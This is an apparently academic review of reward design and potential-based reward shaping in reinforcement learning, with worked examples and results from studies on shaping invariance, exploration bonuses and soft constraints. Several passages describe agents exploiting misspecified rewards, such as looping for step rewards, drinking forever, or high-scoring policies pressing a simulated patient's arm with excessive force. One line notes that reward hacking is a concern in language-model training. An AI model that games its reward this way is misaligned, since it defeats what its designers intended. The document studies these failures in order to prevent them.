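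For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) recruited 30 people with experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, and gave each an hour to train an agent on a version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water task. Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have expressed the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it.

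Yet 97% of the participants added something to that reward, and 53% submitted a reward whose optimal policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid. 83% of the rewards were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were valid when they were in opposite corners. One participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, −1 to being both, which they considered worst, and 0.3 to being only hungry. The optimal policy was to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step. Most participants (83%) rated states this way, by how good each one seemed, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time.

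Booth and colleagues also tested whether the participants had fitted their rewards to one algorithm. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them dropped a reward that scored about 138,000 with a common algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

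In a separate experiment without participants, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking (rank correlation 0.07). Some of the difference was probably noise, since each reward function had only ten training runs, but the largest differences persisted in 1,000 further runs. A penalty weight tuned for one agent may therefore be a poor choice for another.

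The participants had only an hour to work on a toy problem, and experienced teams with more time may do better. But the task had four states to reward and a known correct answer, which real projects do not have.

### Rewards written by language models

Automating reward design does not remove these mistakes. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested reward functions that a small language model, Claude Haiku, wrote from descriptions of 13 simulated environments. The study compared the task reward alone with a reward the model wrote in a single attempt, one it revised up to three times after short test runs, and one written by people. For most of these conditions, the authors trained ten agents per environment. The table gives average success rates on four grid-world tasks.

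| Task | Task reward only | One attempt | With revisions | Written by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Search a corridor of locked rooms | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Get past lava through a gap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Find a goal in four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Added rewards helped a great deal where the agent would otherwise rarely have reached the goal. In the last two tasks, where the agent already succeeded fairly often, it did best on average with no added reward. It may therefore be sensible to keep an added term only if the agent does better with it than without it.

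One of the most damaging errors was a small reward on every step. In the key-and-door task, one function gave 0.02 for each step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, much like the bicycle agent of 1998, and succeeded about 5% of the time. The model also made errors about how the environment worked, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions.

Part of the benefit of revising came from better instructions. When the model received scores but no description of typical mistakes, success fell to 68.6% on the key-and-door task and 11.5% on the corridor. A stricter comparison gave single attempts the same guidance as revised ones, and none of the six differences between them, across three language models and two tasks, was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

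A policy with a high success rate can also behave badly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six published methods in which language models repeatedly write, test and revise rewards, and two of its authors rated the resulting policies from videos. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two simple hand-written policies, which hopped backwards or rocked in place, scored about as well. In a task where a robot scratches a patient's itch, a high-scoring policy at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

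Two raters is a small sample, though others would probably agree about the force on the arm. The raters' judgements of task completion also correlated much less with the benchmark score for the assistive robot (0.36) than for simple object handling (0.78). Contact force is hard to see on video, so a human or model judging from video would probably miss this failure too.

### Errors that do no harm

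*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) argues that some differences between the written reward and the true one are harmless and that others speed up learning, whereas the arguments above treat any such difference as a defect. The paper studies policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of an agent's outputs. Developers commonly use these methods to train language models, where reward hacking is also a concern.

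In their simplest setting, the agent chooses one output y, and each output has a score that determines its probability. During training the score changes at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the current probability of y, r(y) is its reward and V is the current average reward. An output gains quickly only if it is better than average and the agent already produces it fairly often.

Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and a bad one −1, with starting probabilities of 1%, 20% and 79%. The average reward, V, is then −0.62. The best output's score rises at 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, and the mediocre one's at 0.2 × 1.42, or about 0.28. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best output starts out rare enough, training concentrates on the mediocre one and stays there for an arbitrarily long time. If the designer instead gives the mediocre output a reward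 of −1, its score no longer rises and the agent moves straight towards the best output.

This altered reward is hackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues. It ranks an agent that always gives the mediocre output below one that gives the best output 10% of the time and the bad one otherwise, although their average true rewards are 0.8 and −0.8, respectively. Even so, training on the altered reward reaches the best output sooner than training on the true reward.

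Shang and colleagues sort errors by what they do to this process:

- Harmful errors give a bad output a higher reward than the best one, which can lead to reward hacking, or a middling reward that delays learning.
- Harmless errors concern outputs that the agent hardly ever produces, or outputs whose reward is below the starting average, as long as they are not the best ones.
- Helpful errors give a low reward to a mediocre output that the agent would otherwise settle on.

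The error in the half-seen flower bed is harmful because trampling the unseen half earns more reward than taking the detour. It would do little damage at first if the robot almost never crossed the unseen half. But the guarantee for rare outputs holds only below a maximum starting probability, which shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

The same analysis applies to partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only if the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could teach both. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

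The classification weakens the claim that every added term is dangerous, but a designer must know the true reward of each output to apply it fully. Shang and colleagues built a measure of reward quality that ignores errors likely to be harmless. It usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with those results was below 0.4 in their main experiments.

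## Whether the invariance guarantee holds outside the original theorem

An error in a penalty can mislead an agent, but even a badly wrong potential is supposed to leave the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for a fixed potential that depends only on the state, in tasks that run forever or end in a single final state. Most current uses break at least one of these conditions. Episodes end in different states, potentials depend on actions or change during training, and designers often start from a bonus that is not a potential.

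### Episodes that end

Over an episode of T steps, shaping adds

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

to the return. The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), but it can often influence where and when the episode ends, so the first term can favour some policies over others.

Suppose a fence closes off the flower bed and the only route to the door takes 12 steps. Delivering the parcel gives a return of −2 and quitting gives 0, so the robot should quit. The designer sets the potential to minus the number of steps remaining, so it is −12 at the start and 0 at the door. Walking to the door now earns 12 in shaping reward, which raises the return from −2 to 10. A robot that quits stays in a state with a potential of −12, so it earns no shaping reward and its return is still 0. The shaping has therefore changed the optimal choice from quitting to delivering.

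Marek Grześ worked out a fix in 2017, which Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues describe in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). The designer sets the potential to 0 at the last step of every episode, wherever and whenever it ends. Quitting then raises the robot's potential from −12 to 0, so it also earns a shaping reward of 12. The returns become 10 for delivering and 12 for quitting, so quitting is better by 2, as it was before shaping. With discounting, giving all final states the same potential works only if that potential is 0. Otherwise, γ^T times the potential varies with the episode's length, T.

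Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode can immediately reward an agent for failing. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that must reach a goal without stepping into lava. In one version, the potential is the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Halfway to the goal, the potential is −0.5. Stepping into lava there ends the episode and raises the potential to 0, so the agent immediately receives 0.5, while a step towards the goal gives it at most 0.12. Over a whole episode, shaping adds 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so the optimal policies do not change. But an agent that has never reached the goal may well learn first that stepping into lava is rewarded.

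Adding 1 to every potential except the final one, which stays at zero, reverses this. Stepping into lava halfway now brings a penalty of 0.5, the reward for each ordinary step falls by 0.01, and the total for every completed episode falls by 1. The step into the goal also loses potential. In theory the shift makes no difference because it changes every policy's return by the same amount, but it can determine what an agent learns first.

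### Potentials that depend on actions or change over time

A designer may want to recommend an action rather than a state. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the shaping formula to potentials of this kind:

F(s, a, s', a') = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)

The same cancellation as before gives

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

The difference between the two Q-functions now varies by action, so the action with the highest Q' may not have the highest Q. Suppose the designer recommends crossing the flower bed by giving that action a potential of 3 and all others 0. Crossing then returns 3 instead of 6, and the robot takes the detour, which still returns 4. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) make the general point in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* that an expert who gives a favoured action a potential of 1 in effect penalises the agent by 1 for taking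 it.

The remedy is to add the potential back when choosing actions, so the agent picks the action with the highest Q'(s, a) + Φ(s, a). When learning starts and every Q' is 0, this makes the robot try crossing first. Once it has learned the returns, the sums are correctly 6 for crossing and 4 for the detour.

Potentials can also change during training, for instance because the designer learns more about the task. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the shaping reward has the form

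F_t = γΦ_{t+1}(s') − Φ_t(s)

where t is the time at which the agent arrives in s, and t + 1 the time at which it arrives in s'. The agent must give up on leaving a state exactly the potential it received on arriving. If a state's potential rises from 1 to 3 while the agent is there, the agent still gives up 1 when it leaves. Charging it 3 would leave a loss of 2 that nothing cancels, and the size of such losses could depend on the agent's route.

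Forbes and colleagues cover all these cases with one condition. In an episode of N steps, potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies if the expected value of

γ^{N−t} Φ_N − Φ_t

does not depend on the action at time t, for any t before the end. Setting Φ_N to 0 removes the first term. The second is harmless if the agent cannot change Φ_t by its choice at time t, which is true of a potential on states but false of a potential on actions.

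The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* argues that when potentials are computed from the learner's value estimates or stored experience, the 2012 theorem applies to a larger problem whose state includes the learner. It also argues that invariance in the original problem doesn't automatically follow.

### A conversion that changed the best policy

People often find it easier to reward good moves directly than to invent a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore looked for a way to convert any reward for advice, R†, into a potential. Their agent learns a second value function Φ, alongside its ordinary Q-values, from the negative of the advice. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies

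Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s', a')]

Rearranging this shows that the shaping reward γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) equals R†(s, a) on average, so the agent receives the designer's advice in the form of a potential. Because Φ depends on actions, the agent should have to add it back, but Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that only the initial value Φ₀ matters, so there would be nothing to add if Φ starts at 0.

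In a test on a 20 × 20 grid, the advice gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down, towards the goal. An agent that received this advice as plain reward got worse over time because it found a loop in which it could keep collecting that reward. An agent that received the converted advice learned much faster than one without advice. The method also beat several alternatives at balancing a pole on a cart.

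The result should perhaps have raised suspicion, since a reward that averages R† ought to have the same effect on the best policy as R† itself. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. The 2015 derivation adds up the shaping rewards from time 0, so its result holds only for the first action of the agent's life. For an action at a later time t, the sum starts at t and leaves

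Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ_t(s, a)

By then Φ_t is no longer 0. In the flower-bed example, suppose the advice is a reward of 3 for taking the detour. Φ for that action falls from 0 to −3 as the robot learns, and the detour's shaped return rises from 4 to 7, above the 6 for crossing. This changes the best policy, just as adding 3 to the detour's reward would.

The earlier tests did not reveal this because they used good advice. Behboudian and colleagues used a 2 × 2 grid in which the advice rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the conversion did not converge to the optimal policy, even when they explored more at the start. Agents that added the current Φ_t back did converge to it.

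This correction restored the guarantee, but in the same grid, corrected agents with good advice learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that Φ keeps falling while the agent learns from positive advice. If the robot received a bonus of 1 for the detour when Φ was −1, and Φ has fallen to −2 when it next chooses a route, it now subtracts 2, so the advice discourages the action it recommends.

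Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the negative of the advice, and picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on only the task reward counts, so bad advice cannot affect the final policy as long as enough training remains. PIES found the optimal policy in the small grid despite bad advice, and good advice sped up learning in both grids and in the pole-balancing task. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose C to suit the advice, using 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good. A designer who does not know whether the advice is good would have to guess the value of C.

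### Conversions for exploration bonuses

When rewards are rare, designers often give the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, a technique called intrinsic motivation. These bonuses can distract the agent from its task. In a well-known example, an agent rewarded for encountering things it cannot predict stays in front of a screen that shows random images. The bonus usually depends on everything the agent has done so far, so the original theorem does not cover it.

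Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), the method that gives Forbes and colleagues' 2024 paper its title, pays the bonus F_n as usual at every step but the last. At the last step it takes everything back:

F'_{N−1} = −(F₀/γ^{N−1} + F₁/γ^{N−2} + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

Dividing by powers of γ makes up for the discounting, so the bonuses and the deduction add up to exactly 0. At any time t, the agent can still earn new bonuses, but the deduction will cancel them. The rest of the deduction comes from earlier steps, which the agent can no longer change.

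The proof assumes that episodes end and that a bonus never depends on actions the agent takes later. Most exploration bonuses satisfy the second assumption, but "empowerment", which rewards states for how much influence the agent's future actions would have there, generally does not.

A bonus that always adds up to 0 can still help because the agent is slow to learn about the deduction that cancels it at the end of the episode. In the meantime, the agent explores to collect the bonus and finds the real reward on the way. Because of this delay, it can also learn that the ends of episodes are bad, which is unhelpful if the goal is there. A normalised version therefore subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the final deduction is around 0 on average.

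Generalised reward matching (GRM) lets the designer choose when to take each bonus back. If m_{t,i} is the share of the bonus from step i that the agent repays at step t, then

F'_t = F_t − Σ_{i≤t} γ^{i−t} F_i m_{t,i}

The shares subtracted for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and no share may be subtracted before the bonus is given. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM covers every potential-based shaping reward that meets their condition, and no others. A simple choice is to subtract each bonus D steps after it is given, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner. A very large D gives PBIM.

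They tested these methods in a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for a position shrinks with each visit in the same episode. An agent that collects the plain bonus can do better by procrastinating, for example by turning left and right on the spot. The table shows the results for their largest bonus with γ = 0.995.

| Bonus | Training steps until the agent reliably reached the goal | Average episode length afterwards |
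| --- | --- | --- |
| None | never | 635 |
| Plain | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | never | 635 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM with D = 1, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |
| GRM with D = 10, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |

For the agents that never succeeded, the last column gives the average length at the end of training. Each row seems to come from a single training run with 16 parallel copies of the environment, so small differences mean little. But one of the two versions of PBIM learned nothing, even though both have the same guarantee.

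PBIM did much worse in a longer task. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents need a bonus to find them. Episodes can last 4,500 steps, so with γ = 0.99 the deduction for an early bonus can be around 10^19 times the bonus. The PBIM agents almost immediately learned to stand still and never scored a point. GRM worked best with D = 1 but still scored less than the plain bonus. PIES did well at first, then got steadily worse as the bonus faded to 0 halfway through training, and never recovered.

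Their new method, ADOPS, lets the agent keep a bonus as long as it does not change which actions are best. The agent estimates two values separately, one for the task reward (V_E and Q_E) and one for the bonus (V_I). For each action it then computes a threshold:

x = V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s')

If the action is worse than the current policy, as measured by the task reward, ADOPS lowers any bonus above x to just below x. If the action is at least as good as the current policy, ADOPS raises any bonus below x to x. It leaves all other bonuses unchanged.

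Suppose the flower-bed robot currently crosses and earns no bonus for it. The threshold for the detour bonus is 6 − 4 = 2. ADOPS leaves a detour bonus of 1.5 unchanged because crossing remains better, but reduces a bonus of 3 to just under 2. PBIM and GRM would have taken back either bonus in full. Skalse and colleagues' widest class of harmless reward changes allows the same freedom as ADOPS, but a designer has to know which actions are optimal to use it. ADOPS uses the agent's own estimates instead.

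ADOPS does not require episodes to end and allows bonuses that depend on later actions. Its proof instead assumes correct value estimates and a learning algorithm that does not settle on a policy when changing one action in one state would clearly improve it. Value estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a version that introduces the corrections gradually. All versions of ADOPS outperformed PIES, GRM and PBIM in Montezuma's Revenge. The gradual version also beat the plain bonus over 20 runs each (p = 0.038), but this is modest evidence because they compared three versions with the plain bonus.

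### What a finite training run finds

All these guarantees concern the policies that are optimal, and a poor potential can still keep a limited training run from finding one.

Potentials with the same invariance guarantee can affect learning differently. In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained simulated robots that lacked some sensor readings, using potentials learned from recordings of robots that had them. Two standard ways of learning the potential gave average scores of 0.85 and 0.96 times the score without shaping. Their own method, which allows for the missing information, averaged 1.29, though its median was 1.09. In one test with a hopping robot, the best return within a million steps was 3,321 without shaping and 1,038 with the worst potential.

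Many deep reinforcement learning agents learn repeatedly from a replay buffer, a store of past moves and rewards. If the potential changes, the stored shaping rewards go out of date. The survey distinguishes two ways to refresh them. If the agent updates the potential of the state it entered but keeps the old value for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel and no version of the theorem applies. If it updates both, each refresh produces an ordinary fixed-potential problem, but the agent then faces a series of these problems.

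Müller and Kudenko recompute stored rewards whenever their potential changes, and rely on the 2012 theorem. According to the survey, their description does not make clear which method they use, so the guarantee is unverified. If they update both potential values in each reward, the gap in the guarantee is probably small, because each change of potential produces a problem with the same optimal policies. The remaining risk is that learning becomes unstable.

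That risk comes from the critic, the network that estimates returns. Most critics are bootstrapped, meaning they learn partly from their own estimates for the next state. When the potential of a state rises by 2, the correct shaped value of every action there falls by 2. The critic has to relearn these values, although the best action is still the same. The theorem does not cover how well a neural network learns when its targets change in this way. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) adds that the critic must receive the shaped reward consistently, which its software ensures by adding F to each reward before the learning algorithm records it.

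The survey also lists reward normalisation among the practices that can make an implementation depart from the theory. Dividing all rewards by the same positive number is harmless, but many programs divide by a running estimate of the rewards' spread. If an agent gains a potential of 4 when the divisor is 2 and loses it when the divisor is 4, it receives a reward of 2 and then a penalty of only 1. Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 can also make the bicycle's loop rewarding again. If two steps forward earn 0.8 each and the step back subtracts only 1 instead of 1.6, the agent gains 0.6 per lap. Forbes and colleagues turned off clipping of the game's own points in Montezuma's Revenge because it would have made rewards of 1,000 and 2,000 identical.

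Some algorithms cancel the shaping before it can help. Policy gradient methods such as PPO often judge an action by the rewards of the next n steps plus the critic's estimate V' for the state reached. With shaping, this sum is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^{n−1}r_{n−1} + γ^n Φ(s_n) − Φ(s₀) + γ^n V'(s_n)

All the potentials between s₀ and s_n cancel. Juliani and colleagues conclude that shaping does not affect learning in such methods, so they chose a different algorithm, soft actor-critic. Their conclusion is slightly too strong, because Φ(s_n) still has an effect until the critic learns to subtract it. But if n covers the whole episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every action. Zhao and colleagues use a smaller discount for the shaping rewards of language-model agents, which prevents this cancellation but loses the guarantee.

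## Whether policy-preserving shaping can express a soft constraint

A designer might try to protect the flowers by giving the bed a potential of −5 and every other state a potential of 0. Without discounting, the robot loses 5 when it enters the bed and regains 5 when it leaves. Crossing still returns 6 and the detour still returns 4, so the trained robot crosses, and would do so even with a potential of −500. The potential affects the robot's behavior only during training. After its first step onto the bed, the robot has lost 6 points and has not yet learned that it will get 5 of them back, so it may try the other routes first, which could spare some flowers.

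The 1999 theorem implies that no other potential would do better. Yet Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) seem to express a soft constraint through a potential in *HPRS*, the journal version of their paper on hierarchical shaping. They describe comfort requirements as soft constraints, leave them out of the task reward and put them into a potential. They prove that this potential preserves the optimal policy, and report that it made their agents behave more comfortably.

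### One potential for seven requirements

HPRS stands for hierarchical potential-based reward shaping. The designer sorts the requirements into three classes, with safety first, then the target, then comfort. Each requirement φ has a score r(φ, s) in state s. A safety score is 1 if the state satisfies the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Target and comfort scores fall gradually from 1 to 0 as the violation gets worse. The potential multiplies each score by the scores of all requirements in higher classes, and adds up the results:

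Ψ(s) = Σ_φ r(φ, s) × Π_{φ' above φ} r(φ', s)

The driving task has one safety requirement (never hit a wall), one target (complete a lap) and five comfort requirements. Write S for the safety score, L for the fraction of the lap completed and C for the sum of the five comfort scores. The formula then becomes

Ψ = S × (1 + L × (1 + C))

The potential Ψ is 1 at the start, 0 after a crash, and 7 at the end of a lap if all comfort scores are 1. The task reward R is 1 for completing the lap and 0 otherwise, and the agent receives R + Ψ(s') − Ψ(s).

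Berducci and colleagues tested HPRS on eight simulated control tasks, with ten training runs per task and 50 test episodes per trained agent. In the driving task, 97% of episodes were safe and 73% also completed the lap. A plain weighted sum of the requirements did about as well, with 96% and 75%. HPRS had a clearer advantage on harder tasks. With HPRS, a two-legged walker on rough ground succeeded in 85% of episodes, against 29% with the environment's original reward and 3% with the weighted sum. But a humanoid reached its goal in 74% of episodes with HPRS, against 99% with the original reward.

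To measure the effect of the comfort requirements, the researchers also trained agents with a potential that left them out. The table shows how often the driving agents satisfied each requirement.

| Comfort requirement | Comfort in the potential | Comfort left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay near the centre of the track | 39% | 33% |
| Drive at 2.0 m/s or more | 48% | 89% |
| Drive at 3.5 m/s or less | 99% | 36% |
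| Steer gently | 27% | 8% |
| Change controls smoothly | 70% | 32% |

The average rose from 40% to 57%, although the cars now often drove too slowly. On flat ground, the walker kept its body at a comfortable angle 80% of the time instead of 33%.

### Ties and short training

One possible explanation is that many policies were equally good. The proof assumes no discounting, so every completed lap has a return of 1, however jerky the driving. Any policy that always completes the lap is therefore optimal, and the potential could lead training to a comfortable one without violating the theorem. It would not do so reliably, because all these policies would also have equal shaped returns.

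However, Berducci and colleagues trained the agents with a discount factor of 0.99 in all eight tasks, and discounting favours fast laps. The shorter of the two tracks is about 21 metres long, and the car makes ten decisions per second. A lap takes 60 decisions at 3.5 m/s, which gives a discounted task reward of 0.55, and 105 decisions at 2.0 m/s, which gives 0.35. The cars trained with comfort drove below 2.0 m/s about half the time, so they were not choosing between policies with equal discounted task reward.

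Another possibility is that training stopped before the agents found the best policy. About a quarter of the driving episodes were safe but did not finish the lap, which suggests that the policies were still far from optimal after a million steps. Berducci and colleagues call the task reward alone "completely ineffective" in more complex tasks, so most of what the agents learned early on must have come from the potential. If this were the whole explanation, the extra comfort should fade with further training, as the agents learn that faster laps earn more reward. The published results do not show whether it would, because each task had a single training budget.

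It is also hard to attribute a robot's final behaviour to any one part of its reward. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that training is so sensitive to its settings and reward weights that they obscure the effect of a single term.

### A bonus hidden in the discount

The remaining explanation is that the shaping was not policy-preserving in the first place. With a discount factor γ below 1, the theorem requires γΨ(s') − Ψ(s), but HPRS uses Ψ(s') − Ψ(s). We can split the latter into two parts:

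Ψ(s') − Ψ(s) = [γΨ(s') − Ψ(s)] + (1 − γ)Ψ(s')

The bracketed term is ordinary potential-based shaping. The remaining term is a bonus that the agent receives for every step it spends in a high-potential state, and that is never subtracted later.

In the flower-bed example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot enters the bed on its first step, stays in it on the second and leaves on the third. With the correct formula it receives −4.5, 0.5 and 5, and the discounted sum is 0. Without γ in the formula it receives −5, 0 and 5, and the discounted sum is −5 + 0.81 × 5 = −0.95, which is a penalty for crossing. With a potential of −20 the penalty would be 3.8, which would lower the return from crossing from 3.85 to 0.05. The robot would then take the detour, which returns 1.22.

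Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy only if the potential at the end of the episode is 0 or the agent cannot influence it. Berducci and colleagues do not state this condition. Their formula gives a completed lap a final potential between 2 and 7, depending on how comfortably the car is driving as it crosses the line. Their program probably did not reset this to 0, because a car finishing a comfortable lap would then have lost up to 7 points to gain a reward of 1, and would have done better to stop just before the line.

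Comparing two laps shows how much these two departures matter. One lap takes 60 decisions and has a comfort total C of 2, and the other takes 105 decisions and has a total of 4. The comfort totals are made up, and both cars drive at constant speed.

| Part of the return, γ = 0.99 | Fast lap, C = 2 | Comfortable lap, C = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Final potential minus starting potential, γ^T Ψ(s_T) − Ψ(s₀) | 1.19 | 1.09 |
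| Standing bonus | 1.08 | 2.02 |
| Total | 2.82 | 3.46 |

The task reward favours the fast lap, and so does the final potential, because the slower car reaches it later. The standing bonus reverses the order, and in this example any comfort total above about 3 would be enough to make the slower lap better.

So under the published formula and settings, comfort can change which policy is best. The standing bonus and the short training probably both contributed to the measured comfort, but the experiments cannot separate their effects. Repeating the comparison with γΨ(s') − Ψ(s), a final potential of 0, and longer training would help.

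If much of HPRS's effect came from the bonus, HPRS is closer to reward redesign than to shaping, and its order of priorities is no longer guaranteed. For example, suppose γ is 1 and the final potential counts toward the return. A car that finishes the lap with a comfort total of 1 has a final potential of 3 and a return of 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. A car that stops after 80% of the lap with a comfort total of 4 has a final potential of 5 and a return of 5 − 1 = 4. The second car scores higher without completing the lap, although the target is supposed to take priority over comfort.

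### A term that moves the optimum on purpose

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) adds a similar bonus openly, as a penalty. A simulated robot arm has to reach a target behind two pillars. The arm cannot observe the pillars' thickness or exact positions, but it can learn their usual positions from experience because those never change. It loses 0.05 per step, plus 0.2 for every step inside a pillar. This collision penalty is zero everywhere outside the pillars, so the arm can save steps by skimming their surfaces.

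Hao therefore penalises the arm at every step within 8 cm of a pillar:

1.5 × ((8 − clearance in cm) / 8)²

This penalizes the arm by about 1.15 per step at a clearance of 1 cm and about 0.21 at 5 cm. The formula comes from a planning technique called an artificial potential field, but Hao points out that it is not potential-based shaping and changes the optimal policy by design. If the designer used the same numbers as a potential, the arm would lose reward as it approached a pillar and regain it as it moved away, and skimming would remain the best policy.

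Hao trained the arm with pillars of radius 3 cm and tested it with thicker ones. "Safe success" in the table means the arm reached the target without touching a pillar.

| Reward | Clearance in training | Safe success, 3 cm pillars | Safe success, 5.5 cm pillars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision penalty of 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty of 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty of 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
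| Collision penalty of 0.2 and proximity penalty | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Larger collision penalties helped little, since an arm that barely misses a pillar never incurs them. The proximity penalty taught the arm to stay farther from the pillars, which left room for thicker ones, but the arm still follows the same path whatever their size.

The margin made the path about 19% longer, and the weight of 1.5 determines how much farther the arm travels to keep that margin. When Hao doubled the weight, 3 of 10 training runs failed to learn to reach the target. Hao tested only one simulated task, in which the arm can pass through pillars with little penalty, and did not test constrained algorithms.

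### Potentials alongside a separate limit

A designer who prefers constraints can still use potentials to speed up learning, as *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) does. Each safety requirement becomes a cost of 1 per violation, with a limit on the expected total. The potential Ψ covers only the target and comfort requirements, and the shaping reward has the policy-preserving form γΨ(s') − Ψ(s).

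They cite the 1999 theorem to show that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The theorem does not quite cover the constrained case, because the policy with the highest return may exceed the limit, but the gap is easy to close. Shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount and does not affect the costs. The same policies therefore stay within the limits, and their order is the same as before. (The usual condition on final states still applies.)

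The drawback is that comfort no longer affects which policy is best. A designer who wants a fully trained agent to drive comfortably has to give comfort its own limit or penalty. Berducci and Grosu tested the shaping and their safe training algorithm separately, so the support for combining them is mainly theoretical.

Designers can shape the cost as well. This is useful when the cost arrives late, for instance if the robot detects damage to the flowers only after leaving the bed. Let Φ_C be a potential for the cost and define the shaped cost as

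C' = C + γΦ_C(s') − Φ_C(s)

If Φ_C is 0 at the end of every episode, the terms cancel in the same way as for rewards, and for every policy π

J_C'(π) = J_C(π) − E[Φ_C(s₀)]

The last term is the same for all policies, so the designer can preserve the constraint by lowering the limit d by that amount. Suppose the robot may cross on at most 20% of its deliveries, and the cost potential is 0.1 at the start. A robot that crosses on 30% of its deliveries has an average shaped cost of 0.2, so it would appear to meet the limit if d were left at 0.2.

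The reward and the cost can both be shaped under the Lagrangian method, which trains on the reward minus λ times the cost. With a reward potential Φ and a cost potential Φ_C, the added terms combine into ordinary shaping with the potential Φ − λΦ_C, so the best policies for any fixed λ stay the same. When the algorithm updates λ, it must compare either the original cost with the original limit or the shaped cost with the lowered limit.

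Policy-preserving shaping does not work for a limit that must hold at every step. If the flower bed has a potential of 1, the robot's shaped cost is 1 when it enters and correspondingly lower when it leaves. The total is right, but the cost at each step no longer shows when the damage happened.

### Several objectives at once

The same argument applies when the designer has several objectives and has not yet decided how to weigh them. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that shaping each objective with its own potential leaves the set of Pareto-optimal policies unchanged. For objective c, every policy's value shifts by the same constant:

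V'_c^π(s₀) = V_c^π(s₀) − Φ_c(s₀)

If one policy was better than another on some objective before shaping, it is still better afterwards.

A short companion paper, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping Preserves Pareto Optimal Policies* (2017), describes a test in a grid world where a submarine searches for treasure. More valuable treasures take longer to reach, and each of the ten treasures corresponds to one Pareto-optimal policy. The agents trained with 100 different weightings of time against treasure, and the experiment was repeated 30 times. Agents with a helpful potential, a deliberately misleading one or none had all found the ten policies by 1,200 episodes. The helpful potential sped up learning, and the misleading one slowed it.

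For the flower-bed robot, crossing the bed and taking the detour are both Pareto-optimal if we score the parcel and the flowers separately. Crossing scores 6 for the parcel and −1 for the flowers, while the detour scores 4 and 0. Quitting scores 0 on both, so the detour beats it. Potentials can help the robot learn both routes, but the designer needs a weight or a limit to choose between them.

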